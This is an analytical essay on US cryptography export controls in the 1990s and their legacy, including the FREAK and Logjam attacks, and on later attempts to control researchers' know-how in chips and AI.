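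Part of the increase since 1997 came from better searching. Mexico's count rose from one product to six because the researchers discovered a company that sold five. They spent only some of their time updating older entries, so the list may have included products no longer on sale. They counted a free program that hardly anyone used the same as Check Point's, which had tens of thousands of installations. They judged foreign products to be as good as American ones on average, but gave no test results. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA had found that American software still dominated world markets and that some foreign products were weaker than labeled. The survey is therefore weak evidence about market share or the rate of growth. It is still good evidence that a foreign buyer could find strong encryption from many suppliers, because more than 80 strong products would remain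 even if half of the 167 listed were poor or out of date.

Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, shows how a foreign supplier could use the controls to enter a market. German banks wanted to offer banking over the web, but the controls limited the American browsers available to their customers to 40-bit encryption. Brokat sold the banks software that added 128-bit encryption to a customer's browser during each session. By September 1998 it had 250 employees, half of the European Internet banking market and a 20-person branch in the United States. Encryption brought in no more than 10 per cent of its revenue, because Brokat had also started selling banks other software for electronic commerce.

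These figures come from a committee of outside advisers to the US government. The committee included industry representatives and wanted looser controls. The controls clearly gave Brokat a selling point, though it might have done well anyway because it was early in a fast-growing business. Other companies used the same selling point in their advertising. Cybernetica of Estonia promised long keys and no back doors, and Data Fellows of Finland told customers that its European technology was free of American export rules.

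### What left and what began abroad

The ventures differ in how much American research they moved abroad.

| Venture | Where the technology came from | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and Elvis+ | Russian software using a protocol Sun had published | A government review held up Sun's sales; the Russian team planned a European company |
| Network Associates and cnlab | American source code, exported in books | On sale from the Netherlands in March 1998; direct American exports allowed in December 1999 |
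| RSA in China | New Chinese software based on RSA's method | Apparently no strong product for worldwide sale by 1999 |
| RSA in Australia | Australian software using published American algorithms | On sale worldwide in January 1999 with both governments' approval |
| NTT | Japanese chips using published American algorithms | On sale in 15 countries by June 1996 |

PGP is the clearest case of American work going abroad. RSA, by contrast, hired Young and Hudson in Brisbane after they had developed SSLeay, so it moved money and future jobs to Australia rather than existing research. RSA might have chosen Australia even without the controls, and Bidzos pointed to the expertise there. But Tech Monitor reported that moving production abroad was the only way RSA could compete in world markets with foreign companies such as Baltimore of Ireland. Hoffman and colleagues noticed that PGP Inc., RSA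 and Sun had all bought foreign expertise without bringing the people to the United States. The controls gave companies a strong reason to do this, but nobody counted the jobs involved.

Much of the other cryptography work done abroad had started there. Six Japanese companies, including Fujitsu, Hitachi and Toshiba, were working together on software for encrypting Internet traffic. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that many other countries already had the expertise, so the technology was not leaving the United States.

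Foreign companies still relied heavily on published American research. Of the 167 or more strong products in the survey, at least 123 used triple DES, which is built from the American government's standard, while at least 54 used IDEA, a Swiss algorithm with a 128-bit key. The controls restricted software and technical help, but foreigners were free to read American papers and standards and write their own programs from them.

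By the late 1990s foreign researchers were also designing many of the leading new algorithms. In 1997 the US government invited proposals for a replacement for DES, and 10 of the 15 candidates came from abroad. In October 2000 it chose Rijndael, which two Belgians had designed.

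## Did the cryptography controls fail?

The common verdict is that the cryptography controls failed. Foreign companies were selling strong encryption, anyone could copy free encryption programs, and by 2000 the United States had dropped most of its limits. Reinhold (1999), in *Strong Cryptography*, made this case for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the day after the administration announced the end of key-length limits for most customers. Reinhold listed websites where people could find strong encryption and concluded that the list established "beyond doubt the futility of controls".

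Officials wanted to delay foreigners' use of strong encryption, not prevent it entirely, so that evidence doesn't show that the controls failed. A product can be on sale for years before many people use it. Reinhold also complained that mass-market software companies had ignored security for fear of the export rules, and that the controls discouraged companies from building encryption into operating systems and computer chips. If so, the controls gave the NSA what it wanted by leaving most of the world's computers easier to spy on.

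Other opponents of the policy thought it had worked for a long time. Banisar (1999), in *Stopping Science*, accused the NSA of suppressing cryptography, but conceded that it and other agencies had delayed widespread adoption for more than 20 years. Export controls were only one of their methods. In 1978, for example, the NSA used secrecy orders to stop two private inventors from discussing encryption devices they wanted to patent, and withdrew the orders when the cases became public. According to Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, the policy succeeded for 40 of its 50 years. Diffie was one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, and both he and Landau worked for Sun, which had tried to sell strong encryption abroad. Their figure overstates the policy's success, because by their own account cryptography was almost entirely a military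 technology after the Second World War. The 1990s are a better test, because there was little private demand to hold back until computers began exchanging data.

### Available to anyone, built into little

Someone who wanted to encrypt email with PGP in the mid-1990s had to find the program, install it, learn to manage keys and persuade each correspondent to do the same. In an interview with Jarvis and Martin, quoted in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, EFF co-founder Mitch Kapor remembered PGP as "impossibly difficult to use". An email program that encrypted messages by default would have protected people who had never thought about encryption.

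Default settings mattered a lot to the NSA. Diffie and Landau explain that interception equipment has a fraction of a second to determine whether to record each message. An encrypted message stands out and is worth recording when few people encrypt, but if many do, even with weak keys, the interceptor can no longer pick out the interesting messages and its disks fill up. In 1992 a personal computer needed about a month to break a 40-bit key. An agency with much better machines could break the key to one chosen message, but would have struggled if even a few per cent of the world's traffic had used such keys.

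Stewart Baker, the former NSA lawyer, told Jarvis and Martin that the agency expected criminals and terrorists to write their own encryption. He thought the agency would have accepted this if it could have kept every company making more than $10 million a year out of the encryption business, because small companies would make mistakes it could exploit.

The National Research Council's committee found some support for this low opinion of small suppliers when it read brochures and manuals for foreign products. One British program accepted keys of a single character. A Danish program used 56-bit DES, but users typed the key as eight ordinary characters. If they used only lower-case letters, the number of possible keys was:

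26^8 ≈ 209 billion

A product advertised as DES could have only about a fifth as many possible keys as a 40-bit cipher, which would make it weaker than the exports that the United States allowed. The committee had no reason to think that specialised American security products were better on average.

The controls most affected large American companies, which could have brought encryption to nearly everyone. Microsoft, for instance, shipped Windows NT 4.0 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. Americans could replace the module with a stronger one, but the committee expected that many would not.

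The controls were much less effective against the NSA's hardest targets. The committee accepted that major powers designed their own encryption and that some foreign targets already used systems that were unbreakable in practice.

The effect of the controls is also hard to separate from people's indifference to security. The committee thought both had slowed the use of encryption. Use was low even in the United States, where people could legally use any encryption, but the controls had affected that market too, because many American products contained only export-strength encryption. Events after 2000 suggest that the controls were far from the only obstacle. Google, for example, did not make encrypted connections the default for Gmail until 2010.

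### What the Commerce and NSA study found

The main official evidence is a study that the Commerce Department and the NSA completed in July 1995. The government published it in January 1996 with many passages removed, and Banisar (1996), in *EPIC*, circulated the executive summary by email. American companies made about 75 per cent of the general-purpose software, such as word processors and databases, on foreign markets, and every general-purpose product with encryption that the researchers found. Foreign companies competed mainly in specialised security software, which customers usually had to buy directly from the maker.

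American companies were so dominant that restrictions on them affected what most people used. The study concluded that the controls might have discouraged these companies from improving the security of ordinary software. The Commerce Department's press release, included in FAS's *PRD/NSC 48*, went further, stating that export controls in the United States and other major countries were slowing the growth of the encryption market.

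The NSA bought 28 foreign products from 22 makers in ten countries and found that some were less secure than advertised. These weaknesses did not necessarily protect American sales, because customers could not test the strength of an encryption product. A badly made foreign program labeled "DES" could still take sales from a 40-bit American one.

Sources in 14 of 31 countries said the controls limited the American share of the market, while sources in seven said the controls had little or no effect. Sources in Switzerland, Denmark and Britain blamed the controls for a recent fall in the American share. In most countries, however, American sales were keeping pace with demand.

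The researchers also sent a questionnaire to 206 software companies and other interested parties. Only 36 makers of encryption software completed it, and few could quantify their losses. Two had ever been refused a State Department licence, and only one could give specific examples of sales lost to a foreign competitor because of a refusal. William Reinsch of the Commerce Department called the response disappointing, and he told the Senate that the effect on makers of general-purpose software had been "minimal so far" (Reinsch (1996), in *New Directions in Commercial Encryption Policy*).

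The low number of refusals is misleading, as are the licensing figures for 1998, because many companies never applied for a license. Smaller security companies, for example, often sold only to Americans, since weak encryption would have defeated the purpose of their products.

The NSA had an interest in finding that foreign encryption was poor, and readers could not check its tests because the detailed results were secret. The market figures are more convincing, partly because they support both sides. American dominance made delay possible, and it also meant that American companies had not yet lost much of the market because of the controls. But the research ended in mid-1995, when the web was still small, so the study is a poor guide to conditions in 1999.

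### What the controls cost

Companies and trade groups had been publishing estimates of their losses since 1993. Most of the figures below come from the National Research Council.

| Producer or sponsor | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Software Publishers Association, a trade group, citing another organisation's survey | $160 million | Known losses in 1993 |
| Business Software Alliance, a trade group | $6–9 billion | Company revenue "at risk" in 1993 |
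| Computer Systems Policy Project, a group of 13 large technology companies | $3–6 billion, plus $30–60 billion | Yearly sales at risk by 2000: encryption products, plus the computer systems sold with them |
| Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank | $35–96 billion | Losses to the economy over five years from 1998 |

*Encryption sales ban costs U.S. $60 billion* (DRG, 1996) repeated a newspaper report that the members of the Computer Systems Policy Project, including IBM and AT&T, expected to lose up to 30 per cent of $200 billion in computer sales. Ten-elevenths of the group's total comes from assuming that a customer who cannot get strong encryption will buy the whole computer system elsewhere. Some customers would. According to the National Research Council's committee, Lotus Notes, a program for sharing work within a company, would not have been viable without encryption, although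 people bought it for other reasons. But the Commerce and NSA study found that buyers of word processors and databases were often unaware of the encryption features.

Gillogly (1998) reported in *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B* that the Economic Strategy Institute's main author called its estimate the first systematic one from outside the technology industry. The estimate included indirect losses, such as those of companies that avoided cheaper computer networks because they considered them insecure. McCullagh (1998), in *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs*, reported doubts that the figures were more than guesses. The institute thought compulsory key escrow, another name for key recovery, would raise the upper estimate from $96 billion to $140 billion. That is an extra $8.8 billion a year, whereas the Congressional Budget Office had estimated that key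 escrow would cost consumers $200 million to $2 billion a year.

Even the number of lost sales was uncertain. A foreign customer might leave American companies off its list of bidders because it expected licensing trouble or because their prices were too high, and it rarely said which. The National Research Council's committee could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100, but it considered even the lowest plausible figure, a few hundred million dollars a year, substantial and likely to grow.

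Lost sales also overstate the loss to the country. Craig Elwell of the Congressional Research Service explained in 2000 that the people and money that would have produced the lost exports can produce something else, though usually less valuable. Elwell used studies of other trade restrictions to estimate the national loss at 5 to 35 per cent of lost exports. At those rates, $60 billion in lost sales would cost the country $3 billion to $21 billion. Elwell also cited a 1995 study that put the exports lost to all American export controls at no more than $40 billion. The two figures are for different years, but $60 billion for encryption alone still looks far too high.

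### Why the government gave in

Diffie and Landau consider the Internet the most obvious reason for the reversal of 1999–2000. Online commerce needed encryption, and the Internet made software much harder to contain. They also stress the growth of open-source software, whose source code anyone can read and change. If an open-source American operating system was exported without encryption, foreign programmers could add it far more easily than they could to a product whose source code was secret.

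Jarvis and Martin asked 55 people to discuss the failure of key escrow and interviewed 11, including former officials, executives and campaigners. Nearly all the interviewees thought pressure from industry had been important, and Jarvis and Martin judged it decisive. Companies argued that foreigners would not buy products if the American government could get the keys. Bruce McConnell, who helped run the Clinton administration's committee on encryption, called PGP "background noise" in these discussions. Diffie and Landau's argument about open source could still be right, because it concerns operating systems and other widely used software, not only PGP.

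The interviews are also better evidence about the earlier part of the retreat, because they concern key escrow, which Jarvis and Martin think the government abandoned around late 1997. McConnell said that briefings for senior officials never treated the court cases as important, but his time on the committee ended in 1997. The appeals-court panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein in May 1999, four months before the administration announced the end of most limits. Diffie and Landau write that the government feared losing in the Supreme Court, and the new rules helped it avoid a final ruling. Richard George, a former NSA official, was the only interviewee who thought industry had little influence, and he thought key escrow failed mainly because of the courts.

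Congress was pressing the administration too. By the summer of 1999, a House bill to loosen the controls had passed through five committees and was heading for a vote. But two of the five, Armed Services and Intelligence, had approved versions that would have increased the President's power over encryption exports, according to a Congressional Research Service analysis. A Senate bill would have allowed exports of strong encryption whenever foreign products of the same strength were generally available, its sponsor told a Senate hearing. Diffie and Landau point out that by changing the rules itself, the administration avoided losing control to a new law. Vice President Gore, who announced the change, was also running for President and wanted Silicon Valley's support.

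Foreign governments gave less help than Washington had hoped. In December 1998, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to exempt mass-market encryption from controls only up to 64 bits. Then a report for the European Parliament described ECHELON, a surveillance network run by the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries. Many Europeans concluded that the Americans were spying on their companies and became keener on strong encryption. In June 2000 the European Union announced free trade in encryption among its members and close partners, and the United States responded the next month with similar terms.

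The intelligence agencies had also become less committed to the policy. The administration had publicly defended it by citing criminals and terrorists, and its proposals increasingly suited police with court orders. They were less useful to the NSA, which wanted to collect foreign communications secretly and in bulk. Landau writes in *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2014) that the NSA supported looser export controls in the late 1990s. The military wanted looser controls because it hoped to save money by buying commercial software, and companies would not make that software secure if doing so meant they could not export it.

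Reinsch later told Jarvis and Martin that if foreigners were going to buy encryption anyway, it was better for them to buy American products than foreign ones the government knew nothing about. The NSA was also looking for other ways to read encrypted messages. A British intelligence document from 2010, leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, describes a decade-long American effort to break widely used Internet encryption. The effort included secretly weakening commercial products. It seems to have begun around the time the controls ended, so it may have been a reason for giving them up or a response to losing them.

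These accounts fit together fairly well because they explain different parts of the change. Commercial pressure explains why the government kept loosening the rules through the decade. The House bill and the Bernstein ruling help explain why it made its largest concession in September 1999. The controls it kept reflect intelligence needs. The January 2000 rules gave no retail exemption to products for protecting large communications networks, and American intelligence mainly targeted national communications systems.

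### Export-grade keys in 2015

The controls also left behind a weakness that none of the cost estimates had included. Web servers in the 1990s had to work with both full-strength American browsers and the weaker export versions, so web software included an "export-grade" mode with 512-bit public keys. Hardly anyone needed this mode after 2000, but many developers left it in.

In March 2015 Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues revealed an attack called FREAK, which they describe in *A Messy State of the Union*. Several of them worked at INRIA, where Damien Doligez had broken a 40-bit key 20 years earlier. The attacker must control part of the network between a user and a website, such as the wireless network in a café. When the browser asks for a secure connection, the attacker alters the request to ask for an export-grade key. A server that still supports such keys replies with a 512-bit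 public key. The browser should reject it, because it never asked for one, but a bug made several common browsers accept it.

The attacker can then calculate the matching secret key. By 2015 this took less than a day and about $100 of rented computing power. Many servers reused a temporary key for long periods, so an attacker could do the calculation once and use the result against many visitors. When the attack became public, researchers at the University of Michigan found that 36.7 per cent of web servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted export-grade keys.

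Two months later Adrian, Bhargavan, Durumeric and colleagues (2015), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, described a related attack called Logjam. Its target was Diffie–Hellman key exchange, the method that Whitfield Diffie had helped invent. Logjam did not need a browser bug, because nothing in the server's signed reply showed that it came from the export-grade mode. Of the secure sites among the million most popular, 8.4 per cent still accepted the weak mode, and 82 per cent of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit number for their calculations. After a week of preparatory work on that number, the researchers could break a connection in about a minute. That exposed about 7 per cent of the secure sites:

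0.084 × 0.82 ≈ 0.07

There is no public evidence that criminals used either attack before the researchers announced it, and browser makers soon fixed the problem. Developers share the blame, since they had 15 years to remove the old mode. But the mode existed only because of the export rules, and it put Americans at risk along with everyone else.

### What was peculiar to software

Some of the controls' problems arose because software costs almost nothing to copy, so keeping most copies of a program out of a country achieves very little. A few volunteers could write and distribute a serious competing program without a factory or a supplier. The government also had to defend its rules under the First Amendment, which is much less of an obstacle to controlling physical goods such as milling machines.

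Other problems could arise with any technology. A company that cannot afford to make two versions of a product may sell the weaker one to its customers at home. This is more likely when the two versions must work together, as browsers and servers did. A fixed technical limit also becomes outdated as technology improves. A control that applies only to one country's companies depends on their lead over foreign competitors and may help to erode that lead.

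The makers of any controlled product will also push the government harder for looser rules as their foreign market grows, even if nobody can copy what they sell. Diffie and Landau note that in 1950 American companies lost little when the government blocked an export, because they had few foreign customers for it. By the 1990s the typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad.

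## Can a state control what researchers know and where they work?

Eric Young rewrote RC4 for RSA's Australian laboratory from conference papers that anyone could read, but some knowledge never gets into papers. An experienced engineer may know which of several hundred steps is ruining a batch of chips, but find it hard to write down how they know. People mostly learn this tacit knowledge by working with others who have it, and they take it with them when they change jobs. Governments have tried to control it by licensing what foreign staff may see, limiting where their own citizens may work and prosecuting people who take secrets to a rival. Several well-documented attempts failed, but the record is skewed towards failures because engineers who decide not to move go unnoticed.

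### A foreign engineer in an American company

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* justify the deemed-export rule by saying that the most effective way to disclose design know-how is to work "side-by-side in a laboratory or on the production floor". Bucy's task force reached much the same view in 1976.

Suppose an American company that makes infrared cameras wants to hire an Indian engineer who spent three years at an Indian organisation on the Entity List. The company needs no export licence to hire her, because the EAR do not regulate employment. But it may need one before it shows her how the cameras work, depending on whether the design data are controlled for India and on her own status.

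| The engineer's situation | When the company needs a licence |
|---|---|
| Indian citizen who has left the listed organisation | If sending the same data to India would need one |
| Indian citizen whose latest permanent residency is British | If sending the same data to Britain would need one |
| Indian citizen on sabbatical from the listed organisation | For any technology subject to the EAR, even if it is not controlled for India |
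| Indian citizen with a US green card, or a refugee with protected status | Never, while she is in the United States |

An engineer on sabbatical from a listed organisation still works for it, so telling her something counts as telling her employer. If she has resigned, her old job alone does not trigger a licence requirement.

The company also has to consider the rule when it applies for her visa. The New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export* explains that the form for certain work visas requires employers to certify whether the job will involve technology that needs a licence. The licence application may need to include a plan for securing controlled files and rooms, and for screening and training staff. If the company sends its designs to a German partner, the partner may also need an American licence before showing them to a Chinese employee. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed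 exports* calls such a disclosure a "deemed re-export".

A licence can keep the engineer away from particular designs, but it does not cover the general skill she gains from several years in the business. If she gets a green card, she can see all the designs. She would still need a licence to disclose controlled ones after moving back to India, but customs officers cannot check what she remembers. The rule is easier to enforce on companies, which have something to lose and can usually tell which employees are foreign. An online service often cannot tell which of its users are foreign. When the United States restricted foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's AI models in June 2026, including access by foreigners in the United States, the company withdrew both models for everyone (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity*, 2026).

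### Why published research is outside the controls

University laboratories have many foreign students, so a strict deemed-export rule would affect them more than almost anyone else. In the early 1980s, some Pentagon officials wanted tighter limits on what these laboratories could share. A panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, examined the question in the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982).

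The panel agreed that a great deal of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but found that very little of it had come from universities or open scientific communication. Six members with high-level security clearances examined the secret evidence and, according to their National Academies memorandum, found nothing concrete that linked academic channels to specific losses. Some of Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger's advisers had told him that a lot was leaking from universities. Corson replied that there was "simply no evidence for that", according to *Panel Discounts Scientific Security Leaks*, a 1982 press report.

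The panel was more worried about foreigners who spent a long time on an American research project, because they could pick up know-how that the published results left out. It therefore accepted a few restrictions, but only for a technology that met all four of these conditions:

- it was developing quickly, and basic science soon led to applications
- it had direct military uses, or was dual-use and involved production methods
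- it would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term
- the United States was the only source, or the other sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls.

Even then, if the work did not need to be secret, the government could at most bar people from certain countries from joining a project it paid for, and ask for 60 days to comment on papers before publication, without the power to order changes. The panel did not want the government to use the EAR or ITAR in such cases.

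President Reagan adopted much of this thinking in September 1985 in directive NSDD-189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. It defined fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The products of this research were to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control of federally funded work at universities and laboratories, the funding agency had to classify it. Before awarding a grant, the agency had to consider whether classification was needed.

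The EAR contain a similar exclusion for research that the researchers intend to publish, provided they have accepted no restrictions on it for commercial or security reasons. The research qualifies even if every journal rejects it. The exclusion makes practical sense because anything published in the United States is also available abroad, so requiring a licence to share it with one foreign reader would achieve nothing. The Constitution also limits the government's power to stop scientists from sharing their work, and federal courts ruled against the government when it required Daniel Bernstein to get a licence to publish his encryption code.

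Research loses the exclusion's protection if a sponsor can veto publication or keep foreigners off the project, as Stanford's *Fundamental Research* (2021) warns the university's staff. The exclusion protects the results, but not everything the researchers use to get them. If a chip company shares secret process data with a laboratory, a foreign student may need a licence to see the data, even if the student's thesis will be public.

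NSDD-189 also left room for restrictions under "applicable U.S. Statutes", which could include export control laws. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, a 1985 editorial in Physics Today, called the directive a milestone but added that "the proof of the pudding is in the eating". *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* was more skeptical and identified a loophole in the directive and its accompanying memorandum.

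### Conditions on research money

The directive was still in force in March 2026, when the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) warned universities that recent government actions might narrow the exclusion. The main new restrictions have come through research funding. In July the National Science Foundation, a major funder of American university research, told researchers that it would ban them from working with organisations, many of them Chinese, on the government's restricted lists. The ban is due to start in fiscal 2027 (Hsiao, 2026, *US-funded researchers barred from working with blacklisted Chinese entities from 2027*). It will also cover the organisations' employees and replace the Foundation's case-by-case decisions (Quaggin, 2026, *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*).

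The Pentagon ordered 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal funding. According to the Department of War, the universities had to audit the collaborations it had identified, end the problematic ones and report by 31 August. *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (Peck, 2026) reported that some had cut ties by October.

These measures stop a Chinese scientist from helping to write a paper but don't restrict its publication, so the scientist can still read it. That fits the Corson panel's concern about know-how, but the new bans depend on the partner's employer, whereas the panel would have restricted only technologies that met its four conditions. Fewer technologies now meet the fourth condition. The American share of the world's spending on research and development fell from 69 per cent in 1960 to 28 per cent in 2018,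 according to *Rethinking Export Controls* (2020) from CNAS, a Washington think tank. A Chinese laboratory that loses an American partner is therefore more likely to find a partner elsewhere.

### Americans in Chinese chip factories

In October 2022 the United States went beyond controlling what foreigners could learn from Americans at home. BIS told US persons, meaning American citizens, permanent residents, companies and anyone in the country, that they needed a licence to support the production of certain advanced chips in China. Support included delivering or servicing equipment, even if none of it was American. The rule covered factories making:

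- logic chips, which do the calculating, of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or newer (a smaller number means a more advanced generation)
- flash memory with at least 128 layers
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, of 18 nanometres or less.

The 1996 ban on helping foreigners with encryption had worked similarly, but chip factories need far more continuing help than programmers do. Companies responded to the chip restrictions immediately. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits onto chips, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China, and American equipment makers pulled their engineers out of the Chinese memory-chip maker YMTC.

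It is harder to tell how many Americans left jobs at Chinese companies. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 in senior positions at 16 listed Chinese chip companies soon after the rule came out, but they did not necessarily all leave, and some may have moved to work the rule did not cover. Gerald Yin, who runs the Chinese equipment maker AMEC, stayed and changed his nationality. He had been an American citizen, but the company's annual report in 2025 listed him as Chinese. Vince Cate had also changed his nationality to avoid the encryption rules in 1998.

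In October 2023 BIS exempted Americans working for companies based in the United States or in a group of friendly countries. An American at ASML can now do any work that ASML may legally do, so the restriction falls mainly on Americans who work for Chinese companies. The restriction's separate effect on Chinese chipmaking is unknown because the United States introduced it along with controls on equipment, and a factory that lost its American service engineers had often also lost its supply of new American machines.

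### Engineers who changed employers

Liang Mong-song was a senior researcher at TSMC until 2009. He then taught at a South Korean university and in 2011 joined Samsung, TSMC's main rival. TSMC sued, and in 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld an order barring him from working for Samsung until the end of that year. By then Samsung was mass-producing 14-nanometre chips, having started slightly before TSMC began making comparable ones. An expert report for TSMC had found that Samsung's chips were becoming steadily more like TSMC's.

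Liang joined SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, in 2017, and the company began mass-producing 14-nanometre chips two years later. In a resignation letter that leaked in December 2020, Liang wrote that he and more than 2,000 engineers had taken SMIC from 28 nanometres to 7 in about three years, work that would normally take a decade or more. He was quarrelling with the board at the time (he ended up staying), so he had reason to make the achievement sound impressive. But the analysis firm TechInsights did find a 7-nanometre SMIC chip on sale in 2022.

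Knowing which approaches had failed elsewhere could have saved both companies much time. Neither success was Liang's alone, since Samsung already had a strong research team and SMIC had those 2,000 engineers. The main difference between the companies was the machines they could buy. Samsung could buy the best equipment in the world, whereas SMIC never got ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines because the Dutch government would not license their export to China. SMIC made its 7-nanometre chips with older machines by printing some layers in several passes, which costs more and spoils more chips. In December 2025 TechInsights identified a better SMIC process in a Huawei phone, but judged it well short of the 5-nanometre processes that TSMC and Samsung had been using since 2020.

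In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for leaking DRAM memory-chip technology to CXMT, a Chinese company founded in 2016. That December, prosecutors charged ten more people, including former Samsung staff who had gone to work for CXMT, and alleged that one researcher had copied out hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand before leaving. The prosecutors said CXMT used the information to become the first Chinese company to mass-produce a more advanced generation of DRAM, in 2023.

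If the allegations are true, the researcher could write down much of what CXMT got, so that knowledge was not tacit. But CXMT also hired people who understood the notes, and it still had to adapt the recipe to its own equipment. It also lacked the EUV machines that Samsung uses for its newest memory chips. The prosecutions did not undo the transfer. The sentence came nearly nine years after the first leak, which dated from around 2016, and by then CXMT was already a large producer. Prison terms may still deter other engineers, though there is no good way to count how many.

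Other engineers have tried to remove the equipment limit by building the machines themselves. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers. Many of these engineers were Chinese-born and recently retired, and some worked under false names. Recruits to the wider effort received signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan (roughly $420,000 to $700,000). The prototype could produce EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

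Reuters's sources doubted that the team could have copied the machine without the ASML veterans. The former employees may have saved China several years. But ASML depends on thousands of suppliers, and hiring its engineers did not give the laboratory access to the suppliers' know-how or to many of their parts. The laboratory took parts from older ASML machines bought second-hand. It had particular trouble with the optics, because ASML's mirrors come from the German company Zeiss, which has spent decades learning to make them.

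### Laboratories abroad

A company can also set up a laboratory where the researchers already are, as Microsoft did in Beijing in 1998. In 2015 four researchers there published a method for training much deeper neural networks, the systems behind modern AI, and it was widely adopted. Two of the four soon joined Megvii, a Chinese facial-recognition company that the United States put on the Entity List in 2019, and another later went to Facebook in California. American export law barely applied to any of this, because the researchers did the work in China and published it. Microsoft got the results first, but its laboratory also trained people who went on to work for Chinese competitors.

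American companies have been shrinking their research operations in China. In 2024 Microsoft offered to relocate hundreds of its AI and cloud-computing staff from China, and IBM closed its main research operations there, which employed more than 1,000 people. Amazon closed an AI laboratory in Shanghai in July 2025. The employees keep what they have learned, and those who stay in China can work for Chinese companies.

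Chinese companies have also set up laboratories abroad. Baidu opened one in Silicon Valley in 2014, Huawei has research centres in several European countries, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has AI researchers in Singapore and the United States. These laboratories can hire people who would not move to China. Those in the United States have to follow the deemed-export rule, but researchers in Singapore are largely outside it unless they use controlled American technology.

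China also worries about losing knowledge. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. The Information, a technology news site, reported that some employees of the AI developer DeepSeek had to hand over their passports.

The sale of Manus tested whether a company could leave China's control by moving abroad. Its Chinese founders had developed an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, and moved the business to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta agreed to buy it for more than $2 billion. China's commerce ministry began investigating whether the deal complied with its export controls, and in April 2026 the authorities prohibited the purchase and told the companies to undo it. China thus claimed control over a Singapore-based business because of where its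 technology and founders came from. The European Community had objected in 1982 when the United States made a similar claim about American technology. An order can reverse a change of ownership, but it is less clear how it could remove any knowledge Meta's engineers had already gained.

### What restriction costs

The best evidence on how such controls harm the country that imposes them comes from the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that ran from November 2018 to February 2022. It aimed to stop economic espionage, but many of its cases against academics were about undisclosed links to China rather than stolen secrets, and several of these failed.

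*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used the addresses on scientific papers to track researchers of Chinese descent who had started their careers in the United States. Departures rose by 75 per cent after the China Initiative began, and by 2021 about two-thirds of those leaving went to China. In a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent working in the United States, 61 per cent had thought about leaving. Worried scientists may have been more likely to respond, and the pandemic and better pay in China probably account for some of the departures. But if the Initiative caused even part of the increase, it led some experienced scientists to take their knowledge to China, which it was meant to prevent.

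The effect on students, whom counts of departing scientists would miss, may matter more in the long run. Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, found that between 2016 and 2019 ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 per cent less likely to choose an American doctoral programme, and that those who came became 4 per cent less likely to stay afterwards.

The figures for AI are mixed. Stanford's *AI Index Report* for 2026 found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year alone. Together these figures imply that arrivals in the year before were:

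(1 − 0.89) ÷ (1 − 0.80) = 0.55

or 55 per cent of the 2017 level. About half of the total fall therefore came in the last year, well after the China Initiative had ended. More recent causes, such as immigration policy and cuts to research funding, are likelier explanations for that half.

Most leading Chinese AI researchers already in the United States have stayed. In late 2025 Sheehan and Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, found that 87 of 100 such researchers who had been at American institutions in 2019 were still there. So far the United States has had more trouble attracting new researchers than keeping established ones.

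China also depends less on American training than it used to. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traced the careers of about 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and only about a quarter had done either in the United States. Stricter U.S. limits on Chinese students would not have kept most of these researchers from learning their field. The Corson panel's preferred policy, "security by accomplishment" rather than security by secrecy, depends on a steady supply of talented people.

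### The NSA's request to AI companies

In December 2026 the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and to confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The agency had made the request weeks earlier, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The government was trying to slow discovery rather than control who learned of the results.

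Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that their AI models were improving at the mathematics behind encryption much faster than expected, according to VandeHei (2026) in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. The companies had not broken the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had paused the work. On 8 December the NSA disputed these reports and said it was not slowing AI, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

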